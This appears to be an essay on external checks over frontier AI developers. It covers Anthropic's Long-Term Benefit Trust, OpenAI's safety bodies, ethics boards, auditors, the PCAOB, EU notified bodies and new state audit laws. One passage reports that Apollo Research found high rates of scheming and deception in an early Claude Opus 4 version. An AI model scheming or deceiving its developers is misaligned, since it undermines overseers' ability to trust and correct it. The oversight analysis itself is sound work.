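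The SAG's records could help settle the argument. If the SAG advised against GPT-6.1 Astra while leadership still planned to launch it in October, the advice probably mattered, but the SAG's agreement would be very weak evidence of influence if leadership had already cancelled the launch. The framework requires OpenAI to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, so a dated recommendation should exist if the SAG made one. After each major decision, OpenAI could publish the SAG's recommendation, with sensitive technical details removed, and the date the SSC learned of it.

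## Control through the power to appoint and remove

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has legal power over Anthropic, mainly the power to elect and remove most of the company's directors. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar power over the directors of OpenAI's business. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a particular release.

A chief executive may ignore the Trust's advice but cannot refuse to work under a director it has lawfully elected. However, the power to elect and remove directors works slowly. Suppose the trustees learn on Monday that management will release a dangerous model on Friday. A veto would let them stop the release on Tuesday. Without one, they would have to persuade the board to order a delay. If the board refused, they would have to remove some directors, find replacements and wait for the new board to instruct the chief executive, by which time customers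 might have had the model for weeks.

The power to remove directors is also blunt, because directors vote on budgets, pay and acquisitions as well as safety, and removing one over a single model affects those other decisions too. Trustees who think a model needs another month of testing may reasonably decide not to remove a director over it. The advantage is that a board can intervene in training and internal use as well as release, and nobody has to list those decisions in advance.

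### The trustees and their four seats

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Management therefore cannot drop a trustee, whereas OpenAI's leadership can drop members of its Safety Advisory Group. But the founders helped choose the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

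Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees in office in October: Neil Shah, a global health executive who chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That matters less for choosing directors than it would for judging a model's test results.

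The Trust holds a single share, called Class T, which carries no right to profits but elects four of the seven directors. According to Anthropic, the Trust gained those seats in stages, and its appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

The Trust lost this majority in May 2026, when Jay Kreps, another of the directors it had chosen, resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out in early October that the Trust had yet to replace him, and the board still had a vacancy later that month. The Trust had chosen three of the other six directors, and under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties. So for about five months the Trust was legally entitled to a majority but did not have one. It may have been hard to find a suitable person without a conflict of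 interest, but the delay favoured the chief executive, and only the Trust could end it.

The Trust also has a right to advance notice of certain actions. The two examples in loops are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The notice presumably gives the trustees time to act through their directors. Neither is an ordinary release to customers, so the right may not help in the Monday-to-Friday case.

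### What the November 2026 listing changed

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before the company's shares began trading on November 19, sets out a new division of votes. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds one Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had earlier reported that Anthropic's leaders had never held extra voting power.

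| Directors | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now |
|---|---|---|
| Four | The Trust | The Trust, but employees may get a vote on one of them |
| Two | Holders of common shares | Shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders |
| One | Holders of preferred shares | Shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders |

Anthropic's listing gave public shareholders almost no say over the board, which may limit pressure from impatient investors. Their votes count only if most of the founders cannot agree, in which case the founders' share follows the public vote. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date.

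The change that most affects the Trust concerns one of its four board seats. When the Trust picks or removes the director in that seat, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The committee cannot do this if the Trust removes the director for misconduct. The co-founders have no vote as employees, but Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors there, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls its board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. This exemption allows Amodei to serve on the committee.

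One of the seven seats decides which side has a majority. The Trust fills three seats without anyone else's agreement, and the founders can fill three. If the committee and the employees reject the Trust's candidate for the seventh, neither side has four votes. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees might side with the trustees, but they work for the founders and know them far better.

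### Who can change or enforce the arrangement

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the company's outside lawyers and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described several ways to amend the original arrangement, including one that let a large enough majority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. In the charter as it stood just before the listing, loops found no provision that let other shareholders override the Trust, and presumed that any such provision was in the trust agreement, which was then secret. Anthropic has since filed that agreement publicly. If a stockholder route survives and the founders' share counts in it, public investors can no longer use it without the founders' consent, because they have only 49.9 percent of the votes. That would make the Trust safer from investors but more dependent on the founders.

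Few people can go to court if someone breaks the trust agreement. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that to sue, outside shareholders must have held at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year and must keep them throughout the lawsuit. Lichtenberg's figures imply that Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares. Even if only half counted, 10 percent would have been worth about $70 billion at the $83 price that Anthropic (2026) set for the offering. The voting trustees, the company and the founders' joint company can also enforce the agreement. So if the trustees give way to management, hardly anyone else can object. By contrast, two state attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's safety commitments.

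### Who approves a release

Anthropic's prospectus leaves it unclear who makes the final decision on a dangerous model, but the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is more specific. According to Sharma, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, have the final say on whether the company's Risk Report assesses the dangers adequately and whether the resulting plans for development or release are acceptable.

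Before each release, a team at Anthropic studies whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. Management may then delay the model, restrict it or withhold it from general use. A safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee this work. In October its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both of whom hold Trust seats. This is ordinarily the Trust's closest involvement in a release decision.

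The policy makes one exception. If Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the same risk, so that its own would add relatively little, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The trustees can therefore block the plan, even by staying silent, but they cannot force it through. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions, and this clause is the clearest basis for that description.

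The weak point is the word "heavily". Suppose a competitor already sells a model that helps with cyberattacks, and Anthropic's own safeguards are good but not quite good enough. A report on Anthropic's model would need the trustees' approval if it stressed the competitor, but might not if it stressed the safeguards. Management prepares the report, so its choice of emphasis could determine whether approval is needed. Sharma asks who makes sure the company obtains the required approvals before it proceeds. Letting the trustees decide when the exception applies would remove most of the problem.

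Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also covers how to select external reviewers, when they work, what they can see and what their reviews should contain. But because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether an assessment is adequate, the reviewers' findings appear to be advisory. A critical review would probably matter most in the exceptional case, where trustees who are not AI specialists need someone other than management to tell them whether the argument is sound.

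### The promise to pause

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the 2023 policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still contained a similar public commitment.

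On February 24, 2026, Version 3.0 replaced the commitment to pause. The policy now centres on Risk Reports, a roadmap for safety work and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

There is a reasonable case for dropping the promise to pause. If one careful company stops while the others continue, the most capable models will come from less careful companies, and the world may be no safer. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as taking this view and holding that any slowdown must cover the whole industry. The objection is that pausing sets a company back when competitors are moving fast, which is when the promise is supposed to matter. A company that can withdraw the promise at that point was never bound by it. Promising to pause alone may have been bad policy, but Anthropic's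 ability to drop the promise still shows how little a voluntary rule constrains the company that writes it.

It is unclear whether the Trust had any say in the February revision. The right to elect directors does not by itself include a right to approve policies, though trustees can share their views with the directors whose seats they control. Anthropic had issued four more versions by July 8, so a body that acts only by replacing directors would struggle to keep up. The trustees can disagree publicly in the closing commentary they contribute to the Public Benefit Report, which Anthropic (2026) plans to publish every year.

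### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, for not being "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to remove him without the consent of the staff or the investors.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, most of the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and investors pressed for his return. Four days after the dismissal, he was set to return and most of the directors who had removed him were set to leave, although no court had overruled their decision.

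In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains real authority by knowing more than the boss. Altman's supporters instead had real authority because they could leave. The directors could choose who ran OpenAI, but they could not make researchers work for that person or make investors pay for computers. The board could have accepted losing a tenth of the staff, but most of the staff threatened to go, and it risked being left with a company that could no longer do its work.

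The directors also gave the public only a brief explanation. A specific account of what Altman had done might have persuaded some employees to wait, although many had their own jobs and shares to think about.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety vetoes than people sometimes suggest. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal, though Stokel-Walker notes that the precise dynamics remain contested. Employees would also accept a month's delay to one model far more readily than the removal of a popular chief executive, so a board that lost a fight over the removal might well win one over the delay. The directors had used their most drastic power, and Anthropic's trustees would have to fall back on the same kind of power if the company's directors refused to act.

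### A durable check or an unused one?

The best evidence of the Trust's durability is that it survived the listing. Investors bought shares in a company worth well over $1 trillion while the Trust kept the right to elect most of the board. Anthropic (2026) confirms that the trustees hold no equity, so they lose nothing personally if a delay cuts the share price. Anthropic's legal form also protects directors from investor lawsuits if they put safety ahead of shareholders' returns. The Trust should grow stronger with time, since the founders' share of control will eventually lapse and the Trust's will not. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

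*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a LessWrong post written before the listing and before the trust agreement was public, raised the possibility that the agreement left the trustees with no real power. It also warned, citing OpenAI, that actual power in an AI company may not match what is on paper. The filed documents largely resolve the first concern, since Sharma finds "substantial institutional power" in the trustees' right to elect a majority of the board. But the documents cannot show whether the trustees have that power in practice. The Trust's known uses of its power are appointments, and filling a seat with someone management is happy to have is little evidence of what would happen in a dispute.

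The two readings partly concern different opponents. The Trust looks strong against investors who want faster releases, because they cannot outvote it or easily sue. It looks much weaker against the founders, who run the company, can elect three directors and need only the employees' support to contest a fourth. The founders are the more important test at present, because one of them, as chief executive, shares the final decision on releases. Waiting for their share to lapse is also a poor solution, because that could take decades and AI is advancing much faster.

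The sceptical reading would be much weaker if the trustees elected a director over management's objection, or if they refused to approve a Risk Report and the company held the model back. Whether such a refusal lasted would depend partly on money. Sharma recommends that, before the board approves a launch, a company's finance chief work out the cost of a 90-day delay, including computing bills and promises to customers. The trustees would find it easier to refuse if they knew that Anthropic could afford the 90 days.

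## Review boards and auditors whose refusal has legal effect

A research ethics board can stop a study before it starts, and the university that runs the board cannot overrule the decision. The board cannot dismiss anyone, unlike Anthropic's trustees, who can replace directors but usually have no say over a particular release.

### The one-way veto in research on people

Americans call these bodies institutional review boards, or IRBs. An IRB has at least five members, including someone from outside the sciences and someone with no other tie to the institution. The federal rules apply to government-funded research on people, and the FDA has nearly identical rules for trials of drugs and devices.

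Suppose a psychologist wants to keep volunteers awake for three nights. The psychologist sends a review board a plan and a consent form, and cannot start until the board approves the study. The board asks whether the plan keeps the risks low, whether the likely benefits justify them and whether volunteers will understand what they are agreeing to. It can approve the study, require changes or refuse. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the psychologist respond.

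Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, university officials may reject a study that the review board approved, perhaps because the insurance would cost too much, but they may not approve a study without the board's approval. A psychologist whose plan the board rejects can revise it and try again, but the university's president cannot let the original go ahead.

Requiring two approvals instead of one lets through fewer dangerous studies but also blocks more safe ones. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed studies are dangerous. The board and the officials judge independently, and each catches 80 percent of the dangerous studies and wrongly refuses 5 percent of the safe ones. With the board alone, an average of two dangerous studies go ahead and between four and five safe ones are refused. If the officials must also approve, an average of only 0.4 dangerous studies go ahead, but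 nearly nine safe ones are refused. Requiring both approvals makes sense if harming volunteers is much worse than losing a good study.

A review board can also stop research after it has begun. According to the US health department's *Inadequate IRB Records*, a board must have the authority to suspend or end its approval if researchers break its conditions or if the study has been associated with unexpected serious harm to participants. An AI panel that could veto only a release would be unable to withdraw its approval afterward.

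Some researchers start without approval anyway. HHS lists letters sent to four institutions between 2013 and 2020 about studies that went ahead without a board's review or approval. The government's stronger threat is to withhold funding. In July 2001, the government suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study there. The university's board had approved that study, so the penalty was for weak review, not for defying a veto. Because a suspension can cover nearly all of a university's federally funded research on people, the university can lose far more from a careless board than it could gain from any one study.

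### How consistently boards use the veto

Each site in a multi-site study used to have its own board review the same plan, so these studies can show how consistently boards judge. In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) described seeking approval for a low-risk study at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 sent it to the full board, and one refused it as too risky. Approval took a median of 286 days, with a range of 52 to 798.

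About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, but only 12 percent wanted a change of substance or procedure. Most of the rest wanted different wording in the consent form. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants.

This was a single low-risk study from the early 2000s, so it is weak evidence about how often boards stop dangerous research. The one refusal was probably a mistake, since no other site thought the study too risky to permit. But the results show that a binding verdict can depend heavily on which board gives it, and that much of the delay may be unrelated to safety.

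Since January 2020, federal rules have required most studies at several American sites to use a single board. Researchers no longer get 43 different answers, but the choice of board matters more. In 2009 the GAO reported on an undercover test of three commercial boards, which earn their money from the researchers and companies whose studies they review. GAO investigators invented a medical device company and submitted a plan for a dangerous surgical trial. Two boards rejected the plan, but the third, Coast IRB, approved it. Coast complained, correctly, that the investigators had deceived it with forged documents, but the other two boards had rejected the same plan.

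The federal rule requires approval from *an* IRB, so a researcher refused by one board may still get approval from another. If the researcher can try other boards without disclosing the refusal, it has little more force than advice. The same would be true of a safety panel's refusal if an AI company could choose among several panels and did not have to disclose earlier refusals.

### What an auditor's refusal does

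A financial auditor's power is less direct, since it cannot order a company to change its accounts. Managers prepare the accounts, and the auditor, an outside accounting firm, checks a sample of the records behind them. It gives a clean opinion if the accounts are fair and an adverse opinion if they are seriously wrong.

US law requires public companies to file audited accounts every year, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, does not accept accounts with an adverse opinion. A company that cannot file acceptable accounts finds it harder to raise money, and the stock exchange can eventually remove its shares from trading. Managers therefore usually correct the figures before the auditor signs. Adverse opinions are rare, but their number is a poor measure of how much auditors affect the accounts.

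In October 2024, Ernst & Young (EY) resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, a maker of servers for AI, because it was unwilling to be associated with the accounts management had prepared. Super Micro's shares lost about a third of their value the day the resignation became public. The company hired another auditor, BDO, and filed its overdue accounts with a clean opinion on February 25, 2025, the deadline set by the Nasdaq exchange. A board committee had found no evidence of misconduct by management. BDO may have had evidence that EY lacked, so its clean opinion was not necessarily too generous. The case shows that an auditor's refusal can be very expensive for a company but still leave it free to look for another auditor.

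Auditors of larger companies also give a second opinion on the company's internal controls, its procedures for preventing and catching errors. An adverse opinion on controls becomes public, but the company can still file its accounts and its shares can still trade. Super Micro received one from BDO along with the clean opinion on its accounts. The same auditor can give one verdict that blocks a filing and another that only warns investors. Verdicts under the new American laws on AI audits mostly resemble the second.

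### When the audited company pays

The company under audit pays the auditor, and an auditor who refuses to give a clean opinion may lose the client. If the audit earns the accounting firm $2 million a year in profit and a satisfied client would stay for ten more years, losing that client costs the firm $20 million. If signing bad accounts would cost the firm $50 million once discovered, refusing is the better financial choice only if the chance of discovery is above 40 percent. A chief executive makes the same comparison before ignoring a safety panel.

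The auditor Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for it. Enron's accounts were badly misleading, and Andersen collapsed in 2002. Congress responded that year with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires independent directors to choose the auditor and bars the auditor from selling most kinds of consulting to the same client. These rules put some distance between the auditor and the managers, but the company still pays the auditor.

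In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a more thorough reform. Factories in Gujarat, India, normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

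The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the payment, the random assignment or the repeated measurements mattered most. Chimney soot is also easier to remeasure than a model's tendency to deceive. Still, paying AI auditors from a common fund and assigning them at random would be feasible if there were enough qualified auditors.

### Who checks the auditors

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and can discipline them. A levy on public companies and brokers provides most of its money, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*, so it does not depend on fees from the auditors it inspects.

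Each year the PCAOB inspects some audits by each of the largest firms. Its most serious kind of finding is that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with this finding at the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
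| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

In 2024, the PCAOB found problems in 39 percent of the audits it reviewed across all the firms it inspected, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). Inspectors choose audits largely by risk, so the typical audit is probably better than this rate suggests. The PCAOB's *Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) also notes that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. But investors relied on these audit opinions, which had full legal effect even though the work behind them was inadequate. Giving an AI auditor's signature legal force would likewise not by itself make the audit thorough.

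The four biggest firms' combined rate fell steeply in 2025, from 20 percent to 8 percent. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) is sceptical and calculates that random variation would produce EY's improvement about once in 6,000 times. If the earlier trend had continued, the four firms' combined rate would have been between 14 and 17 percent.

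The post suggests that the PCAOB's board, or the SEC above it, may have removed some of the inspectors' findings. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report before the board and can then ask the SEC for a review, and both steps are confidential. The board dated the Deloitte and KPMG reports May 21, 2026, but EY's July 22, which might mean that EY contested its findings. The post describes this as speculation. Its calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the inspectors might also have picked easier audits that year. The companies that hire these firms could find out more, because an auditor is allowed to show a client's audit committee any findings removed from the draft.

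The suspicion arises partly because the PCAOB has lost political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor (JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026)). In the invented example, halving the $50 million cost would mean the auditor should refuse only if the chance of discovery were above 80 percent.

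The PCAOB has also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest auditors have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In November 2026 it approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC must still approve (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That is about 3 percent less than its 2026 budget. The PCAOB has survived, but its oversight of auditors can be weakened without a change in audit law.

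The PCAOB has a disclosure rule that would suit AI well. It at first keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private, and publishes them if the firm does not fix the problems within 12 months. In September 2026 it released parts of two older reports for this reason (PCAOB, 2026). An auditor who finds a way around an AI model's safeguards has a good reason not to publish it immediately, since criminals could use it. A deadline would give the company time to fix the flaw without letting it keep the finding secret indefinitely, though 12 months would be far too long for a model already on sale.

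### Certificates for some AI systems

The European Union's AI Act gives some outside reviewers, called notified bodies, a veto over AI products. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has designated to check products against EU rules. If the Act requires a notified body's certificate for a system and the body refuses to issue it, the developer cannot lawfully put the system on the EU market.

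Under the EU AI Act, a certificate may be required for AI in products that already need an outside check under other EU laws, such as medical devices, and for biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, whose developers have not fully applied official technical standards. Developers assess their own systems for most other uses that the Act treats as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring. Frontier models do not need a certificate, however dangerous their abilities. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and August 2027 for products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, at the latest.

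The developer chooses and pays the notified body, so the conflict of interest is the same as in financial audit. For biometric systems, the Act limits some of the harm by requiring the developer to declare that it has not applied to another body at the same time. Notified bodies must also tell one another about refusals. These rules would have made the GAO's trick with the three ethics boards harder. The notified body can examine the training and testing data and, if that isn't enough, ask for access to the model.

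AI systems change after approval, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning (training an existing model further) should not count as a substantial modification unless it clearly adds risk, for instance by removing safety layers. They suggest that developers submit a plan of expected changes, as some makers of medical devices do, and then make those changes without a new review. This would avoid months of repeated work, but it relies on the developer to recognise when a change falls outside the plan.

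A notified body can have the power to refuse certification and still miss evidence that would justify refusing. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. By the time French authorities stopped sales in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants. EU rules for medical devices now require unannounced visits. The equivalent for an AI model would be tests that the company cannot anticipate, run on the version that customers use.

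Outside evaluators of frontier models normally cannot veto a release. Research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research often test a model before release at its developer's invitation, and the developer decides how long they get and what they can see. In 2025, Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found high rates of scheming and deception, and advised against using or releasing that version. Anthropic published the advice, trained the model further and released a later version in May. Anthropic did not override Apollo's advice, since it never released the version Apollo rejected, but it alone decided whether it had fixed the problem well enough.

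### Independent audits in Illinois, California and New York

New York was nearly the first to require audits. The original version of its RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models, would have made large developers hire outside auditors and report every year to the state's attorney general, but the final law does not require this, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 and a set of amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments take effect on January 1, 2027, and give the state's financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce rules (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones,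 according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

Illinois became the first state to require audits when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe the requirements in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From January 2028, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Each year the auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days the developer must send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, and publish a redacted copy.

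A bad audit report does not stop a company from releasing a model. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is 0.6 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers. The published report may have more effect than the fine, since customers and insurers can read it, but audits happen only once a year and a company can release several models between reports.

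The audit is also only as strict as the developer's own safety rules. The law requires each developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, and the audits test whether developers meet the standards they set for themselves (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026)). A developer that expects to fail an audit can loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the change with a justification within 30 days. The audit is still useful because the framework would at least have to describe what the developer does, and a developer that dropped a safeguard shortly before an audit would have to explain why in public.

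Companies also had some influence over the terms. The Daily Herald reported that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others about who could be an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. Developers have secrets to protect, but redactions that hide the details of a deviation would leave the public with little more than the auditor's conclusion.

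The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that the Illinois requirement resembles one in the EU's Digital Services Act. Under the European law, very large online platforms pay for yearly audits, and a platform that gets a report that is not fully positive must state within a month what it will do about each recommendation, or justify doing nothing. Illinois could add the same duty to respond without giving auditors a veto.

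California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, leaves audits voluntary, so no company needs one to release a model. A state agency must set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a company may pay such an auditor at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. If someone later sues over harm, the fact that an audit took place under the state's standards is relevant in court but does not settle the case.

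Earlier versions of the bill gave a favourable verdict much more force. One provided civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). In another, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). These protections would have encouraged companies to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier, and the law as passed largely removes both incentives.

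| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewer | What the reviewer examines | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, where a certificate is required | The developer, from designated bodies | Documents, data and sometimes the model | No lawful sale in the EU |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | A published report and possible fines |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Controls needed to comply with state law | Nothing automatic |
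| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | – | – |
| Evaluation by invitation | The developer | Whatever the developer allows | Nothing automatic |

In each of these arrangements that involves a reviewer, the developer chooses the reviewer. A second California law, AB 1405, will restrict that choice from January 2029, when only auditors on a state register may carry out audits of AI controls that state law requires. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not take on a client if they have an interest likely to impair their objectivity, and they may not negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from working for the client for 12 months afterwards. Without that rule, an auditor can discuss a job with the company soon after giving it a favourable report.

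The state agency can investigate alleged violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Anyone can report misconduct, but outsiders will rarely know that an auditor skipped a test. Most of the deficiencies the PCAOB found were in audits it reopened without any complaint, and AI auditors will need a similar check if their reports are to have legal effect.

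## Government panels and testers for AI

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can force a frontier model off the European market, even though the EU's AI Act doesn't require such models to have a notified body's certificate. The Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. A scientific panel of 60 outside experts advises the office and can send it a formal warning, called a qualified alert, about a particular model. The alert is advisory, but it can lead to a binding decision.

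### How an alert could take a model off the market

*Article 90*, on the European Commission's AI Act website, lets the panel issue an alert if it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk", which carries stricter duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If panel members suspected that a model on sale in Europe could carry out cyberattacks without human help, they would use the first ground, and they would need a reasoned suspicion, not proof.

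*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of all the panel's members to approve an alert. That means 31 votes, so a vote of 28 to 5 would fail. The alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a contact at the developer.

The AI Office must then decide within two weeks whether to use its powers or close the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the office can delay the start by asking for more information. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" act. *Recital 163*, on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, describes alerts more strongly, as triggering follow-ups such as investigations. But recitals explain a law and do not create duties by themselves, so the Commission can still close an alert without acting.

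The AI Office also may not have to explain why it closes an alert. The regulation requires it to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a company's documents, but has no matching rule for closing an alert, which is the more serious decision. Without an explanation, the panel would find it hard to tell whether the office had found a mistake in the alert or had preferred not to act.

If the AI Office takes up the alert, the Commission can demand information from the developer and test the model. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), testers may get the model's weights and the same access as the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the testers do, and it can appoint members of the scientific panel to run the tests.

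Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a request, but if the developer does not comply, *Article 101* lets the Commission fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The developer can respond before the Commission imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

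In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if there is both a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer broke the Act. It might therefore be unable to block a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

### Sixty experts, three readers

The European Commission appointed the panel's members on June 1, 2026, for renewable two-year terms. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk, for chair. The other members include the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, the Apollo Research co-founder Marius Hobbhahn, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway.

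Members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The second condition takes some judgement to apply, because people who test frontier models usually need the developers' cooperation. The Commission can dismiss members only for reasons such as a conflict of interest or a breach of confidentiality, but it also decides whether to renew their terms.

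This panel is much more technical than Anthropic's trustees, and its main weakness is its limited access to evidence. It cannot demand documents from a developer. If 20 members agree, a rapporteur (a member the Commission has put in charge of a task) can ask the AI Office to obtain them. The office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and two contributors may read the documents, so at least 28 of the 31 members needed for an alert would be voting without having seen them.

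The limit is reasonable because details of how a model attacks computer networks should not go to 60 people in some thirty countries. The regulation could still let the three readers give the other members a confidential summary before a vote, but it does not clearly provide for one.

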